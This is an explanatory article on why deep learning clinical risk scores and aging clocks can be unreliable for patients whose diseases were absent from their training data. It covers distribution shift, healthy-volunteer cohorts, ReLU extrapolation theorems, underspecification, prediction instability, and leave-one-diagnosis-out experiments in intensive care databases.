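# How reliable are deep learning clinical risk scores for patients unlike those they were trained on?

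## What does it mean for a patient to be outside a score's training data?

A clinical risk score is a number that a formula or computer program calculates from a patient's data. Some scores estimate the chance of an event, such as death in hospital. Others serve as proxies for general health. Doctors used such scores long before deep learning. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, and QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. A deep learning score replaces the equation in these older scores with a neural network, a program that passes the data through many layers of simple arithmetic. It can use data that an equation handles badly, such as a photograph or the full trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG,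 a recording of the heart's electrical activity).

Developers train every score on one group of people, and doctors then apply it to others. The training group is often mostly healthy or shares a single condition. The score may then mean little for a patient whose disease was rare or absent in that group.

### How developers fit a score

A network contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each person in the training data it produces a probability *p*, and a loss function measures how far *p* lies from what actually happened. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

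loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. For a patient who died, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. An optimisation program adjusts the weights many times, each time in the direction that lowers the average loss. *Interpretable Machine Learning Model Integrating Electrocardiographic and Acute Physiology Metrics* (2025) describes a typical case, an ECG-based mortality score for critically ill patients. Its developers split their data 7:1:2 into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final check, and ran 100 rounds of training.

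The average loss is calculated only from the people in the training set, so training does not constrain the network's output for kinds of patients missing from that set. For those patients, the network still returns a number that looks like any other.

One of the two common kinds of score in this field is trained on patient outcomes. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 262,554 ECGs from a Swedish region, using death certificates to identify which patients died of cardiac causes outside hospital within a year. Such scores are now common. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a systematic review from October 2026, covers eleven studies of scores that predict death from any cause.

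The other kind is the aging clock, a model that estimates a person's age from biological data. People read the estimate as "biological age", and the age gap (the estimate minus the actual age) as a sign of good or bad health. But most machine-learning clocks are trained to predict calendar age, according to *Prediction of biological age using machine learning* (2025). In *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine*, Meyer, Mejia and colleagues (2025) built a clock from 59,741 blood samples of people at a Bangkok hospital who had no recorded diagnosis and took no long-term medication. When they ran it on people with disease, the age gap was largest for chronic kidney disease. FaceAge, which estimates age from photographs of faces, was also trained on healthy people before its developers tried it on cancer patients, according to *Functional, molecular,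 and digital measurements of biological age* (2026).

Researchers can check a score that predicts death against whether patients died. An aging clock is trained to predict a patient's actual age, so by that standard the correct answer for a 50-year-old with kidney failure is 50. Its users hope for a higher number, but no record exists of how much higher it should be.

### Ways of being unfamiliar

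Let *x* be the measurements a score uses. The training distribution *p(x)* describes how common each combination of measurements is in the training data, and *q(x)* describes the same for the patients the score is used on. An out-of-distribution (OOD) patient is one whose *x* is improbable under *p(x)*. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) instead defines a patient as OOD if he or she comes from a population whose *q(x)* differs from *p(x)*. A man from a very different population whose measurements resemble those of thousands of training patients would be OOD only under the second definition.

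A covariate shift is a change in how common particular measurements are, while the risk they imply stays the same. In symbols, *p(x)* ≠ *q(x)* while *p(y|x)* = *q(y|x)*, where *p(y|x)* is the chance of the outcome given the measurements. Ulmer and colleagues use the term more loosely, without the second condition. A concept shift is a change in *p(y|x)* itself, so the same measurements imply a different risk.

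Patients with kidney failure illustrate covariate shift. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys filter from the blood, and when they fail it can build up to several times its usual level. Meyer and colleagues excluded everyone with a diagnosis, so their clock had few such values, if any, to learn from. Elayan and colleagues point out that covariate shift would do no harm if data were unlimited and the training group overlapped with the new one, because a suitable model would then recover the true *p(y|x)*. Real data are limited, so a model is most accurate where training patients are most numerous, and the argument doesn't apply where the groups don't overlap.

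Concept shift can occur when a drug changes what a normal heart rate implies. In early septic shock (a collapse of the circulation caused by infection), the heart speeds up to compensate. *The role of beta-blocker drugs in critically ill patients*, an expert consensus from 2023, warns that long-term use of beta-blockers may blunt this response. A heart rate of 80 is then less reassuring. In *Is the shock index a universal predictor in the emergency department?*, Kristensen, Holler and colleagues (2015) looked for this effect on the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) in 111,019 first visits to a Danish emergency department. Among patients who took neither beta-blockers nor calcium channel blockers, the odds of dying within 30 days were 12.3 times as high with an index of 1 or more as with an index below 0.7. Among patients on these drugs, they were only 6.4 times as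 high, so the index still carried information but the same reading meant something different.

Whether this counts as concept shift depends on the score's inputs. If the list of medicines is part of *x*, patients on beta-blockers have a different *x*, and an increase in their number is a covariate shift. If developers leave the list out, the same increase is a concept shift.

Patients can be outside the training data to different degrees. Near-OOD patients still closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD patients differ from it plainly. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) gives a near-OOD example in which a model trained mostly on young people is applied to the elderly. Its far-OOD patients come from a separate database with its own way of collecting data. Far-OOD patients are not necessarily sicker. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted two databases of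 American intensive care patients together, the two barely overlapped, although they recorded the same kind of care. A patient with failing kidneys but otherwise ordinary results may be much closer to the training data than a routine patient from another hospital system.

### Measuring whether a score works

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Swedish ECG score had an AUC of 0.872 on patients whom Obermeyer and colleagues had set aside before training. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk will have the outcome.

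A score can rank patients well by risk but still give them inaccurate risk estimates. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, gives an example with two models. Model X has an AUC of 0.78 and good calibration. Model Y has an AUC of 0.9 but adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of every low-risk patient. For a patient whose true risk is 0.1%, X predicts about 0.1% and Y predicts 10.1%. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, using Y would lead them to treat this patient unnecessarily. AUC can miss such errors because it depends only on the order of the scores. Only a third of the implemented models in the review had been assessed for calibration at all.

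Researchers measure an aging clock's accuracy by its mean absolute error, the average difference in years between a person's estimated and actual age. Meyer and colleagues' clock had an error of 7.89 years on healthy samples held back from training. As such clocks usually do, it overestimated the age of young people and underestimated the age of old people. Meyer and colleagues subtracted the typical error at each age, which reduced the mean absolute error to 5.3 years, but they acknowledge that this correction improves the figure artificially. Their simpler clock, which uses seven inputs instead of 34 blood markers, had a larger error before correction (9.06 years) and a smaller one after it (4.7 years). Because the correction uses the person's actual age, a clock that gave everybody the same estimate would have a corrected error of zero. A small corrected error on healthy people is therefore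 weak evidence that a clock measures anything, and no evidence of how accurate it is for sick people.

### Why training cohorts are healthier than patients

Developers sometimes exclude sick patients on purpose. In the Bangkok database, 70.2% of samples came with at least one diagnosis. Meyer and colleagues built the clock from only the 59,741 healthy samples out of 171,812 usable ones, because they wanted it to reflect normal aging.

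In other datasets, the participants select themselves. UK Biobank, a research cohort used to build many health models, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and 5.45% took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) compared these volunteers with the general population in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*. At ages 70 to 74, death rates were 46.2% lower among male volunteers and 55.5% lower among female volunteers. Between 0.2% and 0.3% of participants aged 45 to 64 reported chronic kidney disease, compared with 1.1% to 1.9% in a national survey. People from the least deprived areas were more than twice as likely to join as people from the most deprived areas.

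Fry and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a cohort can reveal how smoking relates to lung cancer without containing the right share of smokers, provided it has enough of them. UK Biobank's size helps, since a group that makes up only 0.2% of its half a million participants includes about a thousand people. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* (2021) reports a comparison of UK Biobank with 18 conventional cohorts, in which the links between risk factors and disease ran in similar directions but differed in strength.

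*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the cohort with census records for people eligible to join. Only 4.4% of participants described their health as poor, against 9.3% in the census sample, even though the participants were about three and a half years older. Some associations also changed sign. In UK Biobank, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health, but in the census they were more likely. Giving extra weight to under-represented types of participant removed 87% of the bias on average, but reduced the effective sample size to 32% of the original. Weighting also cannot make up for types of people who are missing from the cohort entirely, which matters for rare diseases.

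Training data for a risk score must also meet a stricter standard than data for a study of causes, because the score has to get the level of risk right. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) tested three established heart-risk models on UK Biobank participants. Their AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, and they tended to overestimate risk. Unusually healthy volunteers would produce that pattern, although the models' differing definitions of heart disease may also contribute. A score trained on such volunteers and then used on ordinary patients would tend to underestimate their risk.

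Study volunteers are not always healthier than the general population. Taiwan Biobank participants had higher mortality but less cancer than a matched population, according to *Comparison of Demographic and Clinical Characteristics of Taiwan Biobank Participants With Nonparticipants* (2025).

Entry rules and missing data exclude more patients. Ulmer and colleagues started with 61,532 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital and ended with 21,139, mainly by requiring adult patients and stays of at least 48 hours. The 48-hour rule removes people who recovered quickly and those who died on the first day. Azizmalayeri and colleagues dropped every patient with a missing value in the variables they used. Among their patients from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, 6.77% died, compared with 12.53% in Ulmer and colleagues' selection from eICU. Missing values may not be the cause,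 because the two teams used different variables and possibly different versions of the data, and their Boston patients don't show a similar gap. Filtering for complete records also doesn't always favour healthier patients. In Bangkok, it cut 597,781 samples to 171,812 but left the mix of diagnoses much the same.

### A new hospital, a new mix, a new disease

People speak of a score "failing to generalise" in three situations that call for different evidence.

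The first is a move to a new hospital, where the diseases may be the same but the equipment, record-keeping and treatment differ. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* (2023) measured the difference by training a classifier to tell which hospital a patient came from, and found that covariate shift had a marked effect on the transferred models. Concept shift can also occur. For example, if staff at the new hospital intervene earlier, fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state. But a move does not always reduce performance. Obermeyer and colleagues applied their Swedish score unchanged in a Californian health system, where its AUC for dangerous heart rhythms was 0.822, against 0.717 in Sweden. They suggest that American hospitals record more of these rhythms and that risk varies more widely among their patients, which makes ranking easier.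 *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) reports that the AUC of Delphi-2M, a disease-prediction model trained on UK Biobank, fell only from 0.69 to 0.67 on Danish records.

A new mix of known diseases is a milder problem in principle, because every type of patient already appears in the training data. Elayan and colleagues tried to correct for it in Swedish heart attack patients by giving more weight to older records that resembled the newer ones. When the mix had shifted only partly and new records were scarce, the calibration slope was 0.98, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean predictions are too extreme. When the shift was complete, the slope was 0.77, no better than with the scarce new records alone.

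If a disease is absent from the training data, there are no patients with it to reweight. This was true of COVID-19 for models trained before the pandemic, and *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (2024) found that models predicting death after surgery performed worse when the pandemic arrived. But a pandemic also changes which patients have operations and how hospitals run, so the result mixes all three situations. Ulmer and colleagues deliberately separated them. In one experiment, they removed every patient with a given diagnosis, such as epilepsy or a thyroid disorder, from the training data and used those patients for testing. In another, they swapped one hospital database for the other.

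A successful trial in a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a score works for a disease missing from its training data. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, the score can be wrong for all of them with little effect on the overall AUC. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that predictions deteriorated for OOD patients in two applications, comparing intensive care units and predicting falls, and concluded that strong average performance does not guarantee reliable use.

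## Why can a network's output become unstable for a disease it has not seen?

Training does not constrain a network's output for a disease missing from its data, so the risk it gives a patient with that disease depends on how its formula continues beyond the data. In the most widely studied type of network, the formula continues according to a simple rule.

### How the formula continues

The rule applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes each result through a ReLU. A network with one such layer has the formula

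*f(x)* = W₂ ReLU(W₁*x* + b₁) + b₂

where *x* lists the patient's measurements, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, and b₁ and b₂ hold the biases.

For any one patient, some units receive a positive number and pass it on, while the rest output zero. Let D(*x*) be a matrix (a grid of numbers) with a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D(*x*) has the same effect as applying the ReLU, so

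*f(x)* = W₂D(*x*)(W₁*x* + b₁) + b₂ = V(*x*)*x* + a(*x*)

with V(*x*) = W₂D(*x*)W₁ and a(*x*) = W₂D(*x*)b₁ + b₂. In a deeper network the same substitution works layer by layer.

V(*x*) contains slopes, which give the rate at which the output changes with each measurement. The slopes stay the same until a unit in the network switches on or off. The network is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the space of possible patients into regions and applies one straight-line formula in each.

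If one measurement rises without limit while the others stay fixed, the patient's inputs trace a straight line through the regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so the inputs cannot leave a region and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, the inputs must eventually stay in one. From then on, the output keeps rising or falling at that region's slope.

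For a yes-or-no outcome, this output is a logit, which the sigmoid function *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*f(x)*) turns into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 5 gives 99.3% and a logit of 10 gives 99.995%. For several possible outcomes, the softmax function similarly gives nearly all the probability to the outcome with the largest output once its lead is big enough. An output that keeps changing at a constant slope therefore eventually produces a near-certain prediction.

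### What the theorem proves

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, the probability a ReLU network gives to one class tends to 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the region concerned, and they think this is almost always true of a normally trained network.

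Multiplying all of a patient's measurements by the same number is not a realistic model of disease. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) instead let a single measurement grow. They proved that the predicted probabilities settle at fixed values if V has no zero entries in the final region. A zero entry means some measurement has no effect on one of the outputs there. If the slopes for the growing measurement also differ between all classes, the probability of one class tends to 1. In their two-dimensional artificial example, only about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero entry.

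Developers often try to guard against false certainty by combining several networks. An ensemble combines networks trained separately, while variational methods draw many versions of a single network, for instance by switching off random units at each prediction. Disagreement between the versions is supposed to warn that a patient is unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà extended their proof to four measures of uncertainty: the highest class probability, the variance between predictions, the entropy (spread) of the averaged prediction, and an estimate of how much the prediction depends on which version produced it. If every version meets the condition on V, all four approach fixed values as the measurement grows.

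The fixed value can be one of high uncertainty. The proof of certainty in *Know Your Limits* covers only a single network, and *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that putting a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights keeps confidence far from the data below a limit smaller than 1. But that limit need not be close to an even split between the outcomes, according to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). Once an uncertainty measure levels off, it also no longer separates an extreme patient from an even more extreme one, which is a problem for software meant to flag unfamiliar patients.

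### Two networks that agree on every training patient

Suppose that a developer trains a score for death within a year on people whose creatinine never exceeds 1.2 mg/dL. Two small networks with creatinine *x* as their only input have these logits:

- Network A: −4 + 3·ReLU(*x* − 1.0)
- Network B: −4 + 3·ReLU(*x* − 1.0) − 4·ReLU(*x* − 1.2)

The last term of B is zero for everyone in the training data, so each of them gets the same risk from both networks. When creatinine is above 1.2, A's logit rises by 3 for each unit of creatinine and B's falls by 1.

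| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk from A | Risk from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1.2 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.5% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

For a patient with kidney failure and a creatinine of 6, A predicts almost certain death and B predicts a lower risk than a healthy person's. Both are wrong, because high creatinine is dangerous but many people with a value of 6 survive the year.

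Testing on more people from the same cohort would not reveal the difference, because A and B would again agree on all of them. Training does not remove the difference either. The extra unit in B outputs zero for every training patient, so changing its weight does not affect their predictions. Training therefore leaves the weight at its random initial value, unless it uses weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero. Real networks usually start with weights much smaller than 4, but they also have far more units and inputs.

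Combining the two networks only partly helps. The average of A and B is about 50% at a creatinine of 6 and above, which at least indicates uncertainty. But if all the networks in an ensemble resembled A, their predictions would agree and be nearly certain.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and the order in which training patients are processed). The paper distinguishes underspecification, which gives these models different faults, from a structural mismatch between training and use, which would give every well-trained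 model the same fault.

For their clinical test, D'Amour and colleagues used a network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions on records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three network designs with five random seeds each. On ordinary test data the versions were almost equally good, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well they picked out the rare injuries. The researchers then altered the test records in ways that should matter little to a patient's kidneys, shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

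Performance fell, and the versions' results moved further apart. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or moments than those that flipped in the other. This is probably because the timing and choice of tests partly reflect how worried the doctors are. Most patients have creatinine measured in a routine morning panel, while those who need closer monitoring have extra samples taken at other times. The training data allowed networks to rely on these habits to different degrees. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without time stamps performed just as well on ordinary test data, so this reliance wasn't necessary.

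The altered records did not contain a new disease, so the experiment shows only that a change in the data can expose hidden differences. The problem also occurs outside deep learning. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple genetic scores for eye pressure from UK Biobank data, each using a different selection of closely correlated genetic variants. The scores performed similarly on British participants but varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the score that did best on British participants would have been little better for the other group than choosing at random.

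### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes what happens as a measurement approaches infinity, which no patient's measurement can do. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Blood values also have physiological limits, and some developers cap extreme values before the network receives them. Yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a patient has diabetes, cannot grow at all, and Ulmer and Cinà left them to future work.

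They also left open whether their result extends to GELUs, smooth alternatives to ReLUs that are common in newer networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of one GELU network diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU keeps rising in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

How soon the straight-line behaviour begins matters more for medicine, because a theorem that applied only at absurd values would have little to do with patients. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on simple mathematical functions. Just outside the training range, the networks' output became linear almost at once, and a straight line explained more than 99% of its variation. Their proof assumes very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error, whereas risk scores normally use cross-entropy, but the experiments showed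 the same pattern in networks of different depths and widths.

A near-OOD patient can also receive a risk that comes from extrapolating a slope, though usually without extreme confidence. At a creatinine of 1.5, the risks of death predicted by networks A and B differ by a factor of three, but both are far from 100%. Neither 2.4% nor 7.6% would look odd to a doctor.

Xu and colleagues also found that a network learns a linear relationship and extrapolates well if the training data vary in every direction. The error is much larger if one input was constant during training. Data from a cohort of healthy people are close to this case when a measurement barely varies until someone falls ill.

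Many patients with an unseen disease have an unusual combination of values but no single extreme value, for example a 25-year-old with the kidney function of an 80-year-old. Xu and colleagues describe the same gap in image collections where camels appear only in deserts, so the network has no example of a camel anywhere else. Neither theorem predicts what a network will do with an unseen combination, so the only way to find out is to test it on such cases. Intensive care researchers have done this by leaving whole diagnoses out of the training data.

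### Drift towards the average

Some experiments suggest the opposite of the theorem. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions moved towards a constant rather than becoming extreme. This constant was usually close to the best single prediction that could be made without using the input.

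For a score trained with cross-entropy, that answer is the outcome rate in the training data. If 12% of the training patients died, an unfamiliar patient's predicted risk would drift towards 12%. For an aging clock trained with squared error, it is the average age of the training group. If that average was 50, a very ill 70-year-old could get an estimate in the fifties and a strongly negative age gap, which a user would read as unusually good health.

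Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the signal from an unfamiliar input, which shrinks as it passes through the network's layers. It shrinks because the weights come to respond to a narrow set of patterns during training, and an unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input and together come close to the average answer.

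This is consistent with the theorem because the studies changed inputs in different ways. Hein and colleagues, and Ulmer and Cinà, made an input larger and larger, which strengthens the signal. Kang and colleagues changed an input's pattern while its size stayed within bounds, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. A creatinine five times the usual level seems closer to the first case, and an odd combination of ordinary values seems closer to the second. If so, the same score could exaggerate one patient's risk and make another patient look falsely ordinary. But Kang and colleagues did not test tables of blood results, and their claim concerns inputs with many dimensions, such as images, so it remains uncertain how often clinical scores drift.

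They also found exceptions, including one in a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Its estimates drifted towards the average when they blurred the photographs, as expected, but rose away from the average when they added random specks. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A disease that roughened the skin could raise a facial age estimate in the same way, regardless of its effect on the patient's life expectancy.

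The drift toward an average answer can also be useful if that answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible decision, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. As the images became less familiar, the network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. A mortality score cannot decline to answer, and its average answer describes a typical patient.

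### Treatment, missing tests and misleading clues

Networks can also agree with one another about an unseen disease and still be wrong. One reason is that an unseen disease often brings unseen drugs and procedures, which can change what a measurement implies, as beta-blockers do for heart rate. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed completely can have a much lower value just after a session than two days later. A network that had learned the correct risk for every creatinine level in untreated people would still misjudge this patient. Retraining it on more untreated people would make its output more consistent without correcting the error.

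Missing tests have a similar effect. A network needs a number for every input, and a simple fix is to fill each gap with the cohort's average. If creatinine is missing for the patient with kidney failure and the developer's software inserts 0.9, networks A and B both return a risk of 1.8%. They no longer disagree because the inserted value hides the kidney failure.

Missing measurements are common. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) predicted heart disease and stroke from 3.66 million English general practice records. The cholesterol ratio was missing for 65% of patients, body mass index for 40% and blood pressure for 27%. They estimated each missing value ten times with a statistical model and averaged the resulting risks. This is better than filling each gap with the plain average, but it relies on how measurements are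 related in the cohort, and those relationships may not hold for patients with a disease absent from the cohort.

Networks can also depend on clues that accompany a disease only in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The network would therefore underestimate the risk of an unmarked cancer. Training more copies of the network would not reveal this structural mismatch, because the ink was informative in that dataset and any network that made the best use of the data would have relied on it.

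### One patient, many scores

The networks in the creatinine example are invented, but Li and colleagues measured how much real models disagree. They applied 19 methods to the English records to predict heart disease or stroke within ten years. The methods included neural networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and the established calculator QRISK3. All of them ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of around 0.87.

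The models' predictions for individual patients differed widely. For patients whose risk was 9.5% to 10.5% according to QRISK3, one of the neural networks predicted 2.4% to 7.2% and a random forest predicted 2.9% to 9.2%. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 placed above 7.5%, a possible threshold for treatment, 57.8% fell below it under another model. The models disagreed most about the patients at highest risk.

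The neural network's whole range lies below QRISK3's, which points to a systematic error as well as scatter. Li and colleagues attribute this error to censoring, which occurs when patients move away or die before the ten years of follow-up end. QRISK3 is a survival model, so it counts each patient only for the time they were observed. The standard machine learning methods they tested do not account for partial follow-up and treat patients who left as if they never had a heart attack.

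If 100 of 1,000 patients have a heart attack or stroke, spread evenly over ten years, and half of all patients leave after year five, the records will miss 25 of the 100 events. A model that ignores censoring will then learn a risk of 7.5% instead of 10%. Censoring was much heavier in the real data. When Li and colleagues removed everyone lost to follow-up, only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients remained.

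Censoring may be especially misleading for people with serious illness. If patients with a deadly cancer often die before they can have a heart attack, a model that counts them as free of heart disease could learn to predict a lower risk of heart disease for people with that cancer. Li and colleagues did not test this.

Censoring does not explain all of the disagreement either. Removing the censored patients changed the size of the predictions but not their variability. A logistic regression that ignored censoring predicted risks of 2.2% to 5.8% for the same QRISK3 group, so the spread was not specific to neural networks. Some of it may be legitimate, since two patients with the same QRISK3 result can differ in their true risk. But the same algorithm also gave different predictions when run in a different software package with different settings, and adding predictors did not reduce the inconsistency.

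The models in this comparison differed in type, so the comparison cannot show how much a single type varies by chance. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each of their models 100 times and measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of each patient's predictions. In simulated data with 500 training patients, all the models were 72% to 74% accurate. When each retraining used a new sample of patients, the range for a patient with a true risk of about 45% was 26 percentage points wide for a standard logistic regression and 49 points wide for a two-layer neural network. With 5,000 training patients, the widths fell to 8 and 15 points.

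When Miller and Blume used the same 500 patients and changed only the random seed, the neural networks' predictions still varied by 11 to 14 points. They describe this as comparable to the effect of drawing new patients, but in this experiment it was just over a quarter the size of that effect. Even so, an 11-point difference unrelated to the patient is hard to justify to someone deciding on treatment.

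They found the same contrast between neural networks and logistic regression in data from a trial of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The predictions varied most for the patients whose risk was well above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so much of the variation would not have changed a decision.

Small differences in predicted risk matter more when the threshold is low. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using only six predictors. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. For one patient, the logistic regression predicted a 36% chance of a clot, the neural network 37% and the random forest 3%. The random forest's poor calibration explains part of that gap. The logistic regression and the neural network had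 the same AUC and were both well calibrated, yet at the usual threshold of 2% the logistic regression caught 98% of clots and the neural network 82%.

Small training sets make the problem worse. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (April 2026), models trained on 456 patients had calibration curves that looked quite stable, yet the uncertainty in some individuals' predicted risks ranged from about 0 to 1. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (BMJ, 2025) recommends that developers present this uncertainty alongside the risk, but most scores are presented without it. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes reducing this uncertainty during training, with a penalty for predictions that change when the model is trained on resampled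 data.

All of these studies resampled or retested patients from the population that supplied the training data, so they measure how much scores vary for similar patients. The kidney injury experiment suggests that this variation grows when the data change. But resampling a cohort cannot add a disease that the cohort lacks. A penalty based on resampling would not help distinguish network A from network B, because no resampled cohort would include a patient with a creatinine above 1.2.

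## How well do scores work on patients whose disease was left out of training?

The most direct way to test a score on an unseen disease is to leave that disease out of the training data. Ulmer and colleagues did this in 2020 with models that predict death in intensive care.

### Leaving out a diagnosis

The models used 14 routine measurements from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood sugar and the acidity of the blood, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Ulmer and colleagues summarised each measurement with six statistics, such as the minimum, the mean and the number of readings. They calculated these over seven periods: the full 48 hours, and the first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. This produced 14 × 6 × 7 = 588 inputs, and they filled any gaps with averages.

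They ran the experiment on 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and on 38,072 stays from eICU. About 13% of patients in each dataset died. With advice from medical professionals, they chose four diagnoses to leave out: kidney failure, epilepsy, thyroid disorders and high blood pressure with complications. They also chose groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity and type of admission. For each group, they trained eight kinds of model without that group's patients, then tested the models on those patients.

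The table gives the range of AUCs for seven of the eight models. It omits the eighth, a network that learns a probability distribution for every weight, because it fitted the data poorly from the start, with an AUC of about 0.6.

| Patients left out | Database | Size relative to training set | AUC on these patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test patients) | MIMIC-III | – | 0.84–0.85 |
| None (ordinary test patients) | eICU | – | 0.82–0.85 |
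| Kidney failure | MIMIC-III | 20% | 0.77–0.78 |
| Kidney failure | eICU | 14% | 0.78–0.80 |
| Thyroid disorders | MIMIC-III | 8% | 0.81 |
| High blood pressure with complications | eICU | 1% | 0.87–0.91 |
| Planned admissions | MIMIC-III | 13% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Emergency admissions | MIMIC-III | 87% | 0.71–0.75 |
| Newborns | MIMIC-III | 15% | 0.34–0.47 |

Most models had an AUC 0.04 to 0.07 lower for patients with kidney failure than for ordinary test patients, but still ranked them far better than chance. The AUC fell below 0.5 only among newborns, meaning that babies who died tended to get lower risk scores than babies who survived. Concept shift is a likely reason. The training data covered only adults, and a heart rate of 140 and a systolic blood pressure of 65 are alarming in an adult but normal at birth.

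The 14 measurements did not include creatinine or any other direct measure of kidney function. The models could therefore detect kidney failure only through its effects on other measurements, such as blood acidity. A score that uses creatinine would receive values far outside its training data for these patients, so this experiment may understate the problem for such scores.

### Why a lower AUC does not prove harm

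Leaving kidney failure out of training seems to have worsened the result for those patients, but the table also includes groups in which the models ranked patients more accurately than they ranked ordinary patients. Planned admissions had an AUC of up to 0.88, although the training data contained none. Leaving them out presumably did not help, and the AUC was high because some groups are easier to rank than others.

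A score that gave every patient's true risk would show the same effect. Suppose that 80% of patients in a general group have a 5% risk of death and 20% have a 45% risk. If we pick one patient who dies and one who survives, the score gives the patient who dies a higher risk 60% of the time and ties 36% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.78. Now suppose that among patients with kidney failure, half have a 20% risk and half have a 45% risk. The same score has an AUC of 0.64 in this group, because its patients' risks are closer together.

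Real scores can also have a modest AUC within a disease they were trained on. *Development and explanation of electrocardiogram-based deep learning for predicting short-term mortality* (2026) describes a score built specifically for patients with heart failure. Its AUC on test patients was 0.725 at their first admission, although its predicted risks agreed well with the observed death rates. AUC also varies with the setting. Across eight studies in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, AUCs for predicting death ranged from 0.707 for deaths within 30 days of surgery to 0.894 for deaths within a year in a general hospital population.

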